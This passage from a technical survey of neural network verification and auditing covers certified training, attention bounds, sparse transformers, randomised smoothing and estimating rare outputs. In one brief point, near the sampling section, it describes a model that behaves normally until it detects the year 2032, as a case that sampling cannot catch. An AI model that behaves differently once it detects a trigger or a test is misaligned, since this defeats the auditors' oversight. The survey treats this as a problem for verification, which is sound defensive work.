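$$f_1(x) \in C \text{ for every } x \in X, \qquad P(f_2(c)) \text{ holds for every } c \in C .$$

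These two proofs together establish the property for the whole network, and the verifier never has to hold both parts in memory at once.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that finds the contracts automatically, using an existing verifier for each part. In the paper's worked example, two neurons lie at the cut. The verifier first proves a contract that puts one neuron between $-5$ and 5 and the other between $-10$ and 10, but this is too loose for the second part's proof. CoVeNN then samples the first part and finds values only within $\pm 2$ and $\pm 4$, so it tries a contract in between, $\pm 3$ and $\pm 5$. The verifier can't prove this contract, but its attempt establishes $\pm 4$ and $\pm 7$, which is tight enough to complete the proof.

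Duong and colleagues tested seven networks with 20 properties each, allowing an hour per property on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Four networks were image classifiers, and the other three were autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it. For the autoencoders, the property was that small changes to the image should not spoil the reconstruction. The table shows how many properties the verifier NeuralSAT proved alone and inside CoVeNN.

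| Network | Layers | Parameters | Alone | With contracts | With refined contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6 | 20 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 230,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 348,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 706,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

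CoVeNN raised NeuralSAT's total from 14 to 95 of 140. Much of the gain came from using less memory. On their own, NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN both ran out of memory on the deeper classifiers, whereas contracts made no difference on the smallest classifier, which fits in GPU memory. Duong and colleagues also ran CoVeNN with alpha-beta-CROWN, and the total rose from 11 to 59. They did not tune that verifier as its developers would, so the comparison between the two verifiers means little.

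CoVeNN can prove properties but not disprove them. It returns "unknown" if it fails, and none of the 140 properties had a known counterexample. Its contracts are boxes, so they discard every relation between the neurons at the cut. If the two-neuron network is cut after $p$ and $q$, the tightest possible box allows both to equal 2 at once, so the limit on $y$ stays at 4 however long the tool keeps refining. Only a contract that relates $p$ to $q$ could lower it. That may be why CoVeNN made few cuts, dividing even the 110-layer network into three parts.

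Contracts can also link the verification of a network to that of the physical system it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to derive what the network must guarantee from a safety property of the whole system. A network verifier such as Marabou then checks that guarantee, while engineers prove the rest with software for general mathematical proofs.

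### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer's attention heads compute things that ordinary image classifiers do not. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for every token it can attend to, it computes a key and a value. It scores each token by multiplying the query with that token's key, turns the scores $s_j$ into weights, and uses the weights to average the values $v_j$:

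$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The step from scores to weights is the softmax.

Two of these steps multiply quantities that both vary, and linear bounds fit such products badly. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between $-1$ and 1, then $xy$ is 0 at the centre of the region, but the best linear bounds there allow anything from $-1$ to 1. The softmax adds a different problem, because its weights always sum to 1 and bounding each one separately ignores this constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Judged by these ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But the first and third sum to at least 0.7, so the second is at most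 0.3 and the first exceeds it by at least 0.2.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that attention heads are hard to verify because they multiply the query by the key. If the query varies, finding a head's worst case over a box is NP-hard even with two tokens, but if the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time, softmax included. Fixing the last word of a prompt, however, fixes its query only in the first layer. Its vector picks up information from earlier words there, so its query varies in every later layer.

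Ataei also shows that methods such as CROWN are loose on attention because they bound one operation at a time and add up the worst error of each, although no single input may cause all of those errors together. His own method bounds the operations jointly, and its error shrinks with the square of the region's radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter while roughly halving how far the output can move. His bounds were tighter than CROWN's on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But he bounded each head separately, with changes applied directly to the vectors it reads, so the result is not a proof about the whole model.

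### What researchers have run on transformers

Work on whole transformers began with small models. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which extends zonotopes to regions defined by a limit on the total size of a change as well as by a separate limit on each number. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented adjustable bounds that verify many instances earlier methods could not, and their advantage grows with depth.

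Most of this work defines the region as small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens. A large enough region can cover word substitutions, but not insertions or deletions, because those change the number of tokens.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues scaled verification to GPT-2 small and, in some tests, to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They used polynomial zonotopes, whose formulas may contain products of the unknowns, so multiplying a query by a key introduces no error. But the number of terms grows quickly, since multiplying two formulas with 100 terms each gives 10,000 terms, and multiplying two of those gives 100 million. To handle many layers, they approximated the stack of layers by a linear function around the original input and added an error term for the difference.

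They prove their results for the first layer. For later layers and for the whole model, they estimate the error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, which was 2 in the end-to-end tests on GPT-2. Sampling can miss the worst case, so these results are not proofs, although attacks on 150 inputs, each at three radii, found no counterexample. A rigorous error term exists, but it is far larger. On a four-layer toy transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the rigorous one. On GPT-2 medium, their method certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases.

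The regions were also tiny. At the calibrated radii of 0.001 to 0.002, a vector moves only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token. Such a region contains no other sentence, so even a complete proof would not show how the model responds to a reworded prompt.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) propose composing proofs block by block through a full language model, but they acknowledge that this is still a plan.

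### Weighted automata and the limits of black-box checking

A more radical abstraction would replace the language model with a weighted automaton, a machine that reads a text one token at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and multiplies a weight into its result at each move. Researchers have long had algorithms for comparing weighted automata and checking their properties. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose converting transformers into such automata.

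The reduction first rewrites attention as a process that reads tokens in order and keeps two running totals, the numerator and the denominator of the weighted average. It then tabulates the result for every way of joining a beginning to an ending, each up to a maximum length, and compresses the table into an automaton. The obstacle is the size of the table, which has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two. The reduction also covers only a simplified transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, so it remains a proposal for real language models.

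They also give a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of some automaton. If the two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, summed over all texts, the probability of any set of texts differs by at most $\varepsilon/2$. A proof that the automaton never produces a forbidden text would then support only the claim that the model produces one with probability at most $\varepsilon/2$.

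Agarwal and colleagues motivate the approach with a lower bound for black-box verifiers, which have access to a model's answers but not its weights. To prove that no prompt in a set causes a fault, such a verifier must in the worst case try every prompt, because the answers so far would be the same if the model failed only on an untried prompt. For 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about $10^{94}$ queries. The bound doesn't apply to anyone who can read the weights, which is one reason to look inside a model if the aim is a region claim. It also doesn't apply to rate claims.

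### The structure each abstraction needs

Set abstractions have reached the largest networks, but mostly where the region leaves few neurons unstable. With contracts, verifiers went from handling 20-layer classifiers to handling one with 110 layers, on properties whose proofs did not depend on how the neurons at the cut varied together. Merging requires neurons that hardly vary over the region, and the $3n$ proof requires parts that barely influence one another. A network of any size can have any of these features, and adding parameters does not by itself remove them.

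Such structure is harder to find in transformers, because attention lets tokens influence one another by multiplying quantities that vary together. An explanation of a language model could supply it, for instance by showing that only a few components matter for a behaviour. But the explanation would serve as an abstraction only with a proven bound on the effect of everything it leaves out.

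## Networks trained to be easier to check

Developers who control a network's training can build in structure that makes the network easier to check. In certified training, verification researchers compute a bound on the network's worst case and include it in the training loss. Interpretability researchers have tried something similar with language models, forcing nearly all the weights to zero so that circuits are small enough to read.

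### Training against a bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $\ell$, a number that measures how poorly the network's scores fit the correct label $y$. A robust network needs a low loss on the worst image in the region $X$ around each training image, but finding that image exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss on an image $x_{\text{adv}}$ found by an attack, which may be too low. Certified training uses a loss computed from a verifier's bounds, which may be too high:

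$$\ell(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in X} \ell(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \ell(\hat z, y) .$$

Here $\hat z$ is a list of scores that gives the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, computed $\hat z$ by interval propagation and minimised

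$$\kappa\,\ell(f(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y) .$$

Training began with $\kappa = 1$ and a region of radius zero, which is ordinary training, and then $\kappa$ gradually fell to one half as the region grew. The method is fast because interval propagation takes little computation. One pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds for a small digit classifier, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier certified method with a more elaborate relaxation.

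The two-neuron network from earlier shows how this tightens a bound. Suppose training can scale the weights on $b$ by a factor $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + tb), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - tb), \qquad y = p + q .$$

The true maximum of $y$ is 2 for every such $t$, but interval propagation gives a limit of $2(1+t)$, so training that penalises the limit will reduce $t$. Reducing $t$ from 1 to 0.25 lowers the limit from 4 to 2.5, which is enough to prove the original property without linear relaxation or splits. This also makes the network less sensitive to $b$. When $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, its output falls from 1 to 0.25, and if the right answer depends on $b$, the network will make more mistakes.

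Gowal and colleagues found that real networks adapt in the same way. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at a radius of 8/255, interval propagation alone failed to certify 68.44% of test images, counting those the network misclassified. An exact solver given ten minutes per image still failed on 67.96%. At 2/255 the solver helped more, reducing failures from 55.88% to 49.98%. Training can therefore largely prevent interval bounds from loosening with depth.

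### Why looser bounds can train better

Linear relaxations give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, so they penalise the network less for outputs it cannot produce. Methods that train on them still consistently do worse than interval training, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They cite two explanations from earlier work. One is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The other is that interval training, unlike training on other bounds, produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly accurate.

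CROWN's rule for choosing its lower lines can create a discontinuity. In the original two-neuron network, the rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a lower limit of $-2$ on $y$. If training subtracts any amount, however small, from both neurons' inputs, the rule switches both slopes to 0 and the limit jumps to 0. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which doesn't reflect such a jump.

Interval training has the opposite fault of restricting the network too much. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, moderated it by mixing the two losses:

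$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \alpha\,\ell(\hat z, y) .$$

They called this method MTL-IBP. The best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. The mixed loss can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low loss doesn't prove the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the finished network with branch and bound.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. In the results that Melis and colleagues compiled, switching from pure interval training to the mixed loss at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.41% and standard accuracy, measured on unaltered images, from 67.49% to 78.82%. At 8/255, the switch raised standard accuracy from 48.51% to 54.28% but hardly changed certified accuracy, which went from 35.28% to 35.41%.

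De Palma and colleagues also found that, contrary to a common assumption, the training losses closest to the true worst case did not produce the networks with the best balance of accuracy and robustness. They estimated the worst case on 100 images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds against each rival label. Losses above this estimate worked better at 2/255, and losses below it worked better at 8/255. Training therefore does not need an accurate bound, although the final proof does.

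### The price in accuracy

The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in three ways. The mixed-loss figures come from Ladner and colleagues (2026) and describe the seven-layer networks whose timeouts were discussed earlier. Melis and colleagues trained the adversarial networks, which also have seven layers. The ordinary network is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for which *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) lists a test error of 5.8%.

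| Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94.2% | Not tested |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | About 0% |
| Mixed loss | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 73.55% | About 0% |
| Mixed loss | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

The mixed-loss network's standard accuracy is about 11 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's at the smaller radius and 37 points lower at the larger one. Part of the gap comes from the difference in architecture and part from robustness itself, since adversarial training also lowers accuracy.

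The adversarial networks resisted a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of images at 2/255 and 41.99% at 8/255, so they appear to be more robust than their certified accuracy of "about 0%" would indicate. That figure is rough, because it is based on the verifier failing to prove any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues trained a second set of networks with the same architecture but added an interval term to the loss. The same verifier certified far more images for these networks, 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255.

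At 8/255, attacks failed on 36.69% of images for the second network, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by less than a point. The certified accuracy is low because the network misclassifies many images or is not robust on them. Certified training reduced the computation needed to verify the network, but it also made the network less accurate.

Better training methods have raised certified accuracy mainly for small regions. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 50.02% at a radius of 2/255 and 32.04% at 8/255. The figures in the table are 16 points higher at the smaller radius but only about 3.5 points higher at the larger one.

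Changing the architecture gave higher certified accuracy at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports record results, with SortNet as the exception. SortNet is designed so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. One forward pass therefore proves robustness if the correct label's score exceeds every other by more than $2\varepsilon$. SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, but its 56.94% at 2/255 is well below that of the mixed-loss networks.

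### Whether more parameters or data help

Larger networks usually fit their training data better, so they might recover some of the lost accuracy. Ladner and colleagues reported that widening the networks raised standard accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by 0.6 at 8/255 and by 0.7 on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy rose slightly on TinyImageNet, from 27.81% to 28.35%, but fell in both CIFAR-10 settings. Timeouts might explain the fall at 2/255, but few images timed out at 8/255. Even if all of those images were robust on the wider network, its certified accuracy would be 35.92%, less than half a point above what the verifier proved for the narrower one. These results cover only three pairs of networks of one design, but they give little sign that width alone would recover the lost accuracy.

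The effect of more data is harder to judge by comparing datasets. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). But TinyImageNet also has 200 labels instead of ten, so the comparison can't separate any benefit of the extra images from the effect of the harder task.

Certified accuracy is lower on harder tasks. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with eight million parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The network classified 16% of images correctly, compared with 51% under ordinary training, and they could certify 6.13% at a radius of 1/255. De Palma and colleagues later reached 22.73% standard and 13.30% certified accuracy. They contrast certified results like these with an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier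 that stayed correct under attack on 57.70% of images at 4/255, a radius four times as large.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream, so tracing a behaviour can lead through thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI that lack most of those connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

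The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task when every other component was frozen at its average activation. They counted the connections in each of these circuits and averaged over the tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

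The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies that type to the end of the string. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took roughly a day of work.

Another of these circuits showed that reading a model can uncover faults. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. In the terms used earlier, the circuit helped them establish an existence claim.

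Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because their scattered nonzero weights don't form the dense blocks of numbers that hardware multiplies fastest. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other work.

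Model size had a more encouraging effect here than in certified training. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. Allowing fewer nonzero weights at a fixed width made circuits smaller but predictions worse. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes both this limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems.

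### Later tests of sparse models

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models trained to suggest steps in formal mathematical proofs, with about 416 million parameters, up to 90% of them zero. The sparsest have about 42 million nonzero weights, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues had reached.

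Restricting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. To test whether the neurons were readable, they had a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's error. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave its answer, and the median circuit had 12. But each circuit explains only one prediction by a very small model.

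A small circuit can also be wrong. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 components that did this more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned this rule.

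Drori also pruned a model on sentences about two people of opposite sex, where the right pronoun refers to the first person. A circuit can get these right by looking only at the second name and choosing the pronoun that doesn't match it. When both people were the same sex, the full model still answered correctly 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The pruning variant used here set deleted components to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing the components at their averages, but may have made the circuits less faithful.

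Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the strictest tests of faithfulness. Sparse training makes the model easier to read, but someone still has to show that the interpretation is correct. Certified training, by contrast, ends with a separate proof for each image that holds for every input in the region.

### When the model is already finished

Neither approach helps an auditor who receives a finished model. Retraining it would produce a different model, and a proof or circuit for the new one may not apply to the original. Certified training also requires the developer to choose the property in advance, because the loss only includes bounds for the regions used in training. For example, training a network to withstand small pixel changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand rotations.

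Gao and colleagues tried to get around this with bridges, small maps that translate between the activations of an existing model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. They used a bridge to transfer a change in the sparse model's "quotation type" signal to an ordinary four-layer model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. These tests suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but an auditor would need to know how closely they match on every input that matters.

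The sparse model is also very expensive to train, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret an entire frontier model this way. They suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to pretrain an interpretable model a downside of the method, but accepts it because the method makes the circuits so clean.

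## Guarantees about probability instead of every input

Auditors can avoid most of the work described so far by settling for a rate claim, which allows faults as long as they are rare. The number of random runs needed to support such a claim doesn't depend on the network's structure.

### Plain sampling

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs and an auditor draws $N$ inputs independently. The chance of seeing no faults is

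$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

which falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. An auditor who sees no faults can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/N$. A single fault among the $N$ runs raises this limit to about $4.7/N$.

Showing that a rate is under one in a million takes 3 million trials without a fault. Consider a language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and let each trial run for 1,000 tokens. The total is

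$$\underbrace{3\times10^{6}}_{\text{trials}} \times \underbrace{10^{3}}_{\text{tokens}} \times \underbrace{2\times10^{11}}_{\text{operations per token}} = 6\times10^{20} \text{ operations.}$$

One H100 processor running at its peak rate would finish in a week. Training such a model on ten trillion tokens would take ten thousand times as much compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

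Testing a model twice as large takes twice as much compute. Stricter claims increase the compute faster, since a limit of one in a billion takes 1,000 times as many trials as one in a million. That many trials would use about a tenth of the training compute. A person or another model also has to judge every answer. If the judge detects only half of the faults, the limit doubles to $6/N$.

The limit on the fault rate holds only for the distribution of prompts sampled, so it weakens when users' habits change. If no prompt becomes more than $k$ times as likely as before, the fault rate can rise by at most a factor of $k$. With $k = 1{,}000$, a limit of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. But someone who repeatedly sends the same rare prompt can make it $10^{30}$ times as likely, which makes the limit useless.

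Sampling can reveal very little about the worst case, as in the network made of twenty copies, whose total output can reach 40. If every input is drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, the total exceeds 39 with a probability below $10^{-30}$, so no feasible sample would include such a case. But anyone who can read the weights can choose an input that produces 40 in a single forward pass.

A model could also behave differently when it detects a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling today's prompts would not reveal this change in behaviour, however many samples were taken.

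### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to support a region claim. Instead of classifying an image $x$ once, the system classifies many copies of it with random noise added and returns the most common label. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \text{the label that } f(x+\eta) \text{ is most likely to return}, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

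which means that every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning label on a noisy copy, and suppose it is above one half. Moving the image slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so $p_A$ can't fall suddenly. It falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning label from the rest. Even then, after the image moves a distance $r$, the probability is still

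$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. This stays above one half, so the label can't change, as long as $r$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this guarantee is tight. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 0.5 requires $p_A$ to be at least 84%. If the true value is 95%, a few hundred noisy copies are usually enough to show with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 84%.

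Larger radii need many more copies. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the auditor can conclude only that $p_A$ is above about $1 - 7/n$, again with 99.9% confidence. That limits the radius to $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 copies, $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000.

The calculation uses only the network's answers, so there are no bounds to loosen from layer to layer. The total number of multiplications is the number of copies times the multiplications in one forward pass. For a network that needs four billion multiplications per image, 100,000 copies would take 40 seconds on the processor assumed earlier, which does ten trillion a second. This is why smoothing reached full-sized ImageNet classifiers at a time when no other certified defence had proved feasible on them. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues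 reached 71% at the same radius in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

The radius measures the total size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, so it is hard to compare with the per-pixel limits in earlier sections. Changing all $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ moves the image a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so a radius $R$ covers every per-pixel change up to $R/\sqrt d$. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but only 0.33/255 on an ImageNet image with 150,528. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet would take a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, and noise three times as large as the range from black to white would hide the picture.

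*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes, as well as several negative results about smoothing. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) aims to enlarge the radius by also sampling from a second noise distribution.

Within its radius, the guarantee holds against an adversary who knows the network completely, because the auditor draws the noise after the adversary has chosen the image. The only uncertainty is the small chance that the noisy copies were unrepresentative. But the guarantee is only that the label stays constant, and the label may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same certificates to measure an attack's strength by the size of the region around the attacking image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

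The guarantee also applies to $g$, not $f$. An auditor who smooths a finished model certifies a new system, which is slower because it classifies many copies of the input for each answer. The method suits classifiers because their labels are easy to count. A chatbot's long answers would rarely match word for word, so an auditor would first have to sort them into a few categories, such as "cites a real work" and "invents a citation".

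### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Sampling $N$ inputs cannot distinguish between probabilities far below $1/N$. After 65,536 runs without a fault, the true rate could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether other methods could do better with the same number of runs. The paper is part of a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment.

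The researchers tested the methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, drawn from eight distributions such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 output tokens that the model produced with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They found the true probabilities by running the model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs, then gave each method a budget of about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs.

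Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model fails on half of the prompts containing a certain word, and the word occurs in one prompt in a million. An auditor could run perhaps a few hundred prompts containing that word, find a failure rate of about one half, and divide by a million to estimate the true rate. The hard part is finding the word. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adjusts the probability of each token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole prompts, favouring those that raise the target token's score.

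A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses ordinary inputs instead of looking for such prompts. It records the model's final activations on $n$ inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This produces $n^2$ artificial activations from $n$ runs, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion.

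The table shows each method's average loss, where lower is better. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$. The best constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would almost never produce the target token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
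| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All three methods beat the constant guess, but none is precise. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about four times too low or eleven times too high. Two of the methods also got worse as the models got deeper, although three tiny models aren't enough to establish a trend. Quadratic logit decomposition still did worse than importance sampling when given many more samples, which suggests that the decomposition's independence assumption caused the gap.

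These losses also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in an audit, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor would not have these probabilities. Wu and Hilton needed to rescale because importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

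Their own estimator reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of $10^{-8}$ can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and makes varied copies of them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted for much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might reasonably prefer. Plain sampling provides an upper limit with a stated confidence, but neither of these methods does.

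### Heuristic explanations

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling did better in these tests, but it has to find inputs that cause the fault, which can be infeasible. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. There is no practical way to find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

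The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to apply this kind of reasoning to whole networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and each bound adds slack. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts do not interact unless someone has pointed out that they do. Mathematicians reason like this when they guess that a tenth of the digits of $\pi$ are zeros, which nobody has proved. The conclusion is a best estimate that may change if someone finds more structure.

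Surprise accounting is ARC's way to measure how good such an explanation is. It adds up two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation.}$$

The worked example is a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible input combinations is a separate coincidence worth one bit, for a total of 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and leaves $256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106$ bits unexplained, for a total of about 107.

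The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Stating this takes 23 bits, one for each matching detail in the gates, and leaves nothing unexplained. The best explanation here is also a proof, but an explanation doesn't have to be a proof. ARC's researchers also wrote a heuristic explanation for a small transformer previously studied in work on compact proofs, which use an understanding of a model to shorten a proof about it. The explanation's estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven lower limits were.

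### Matching the accuracy of sampling

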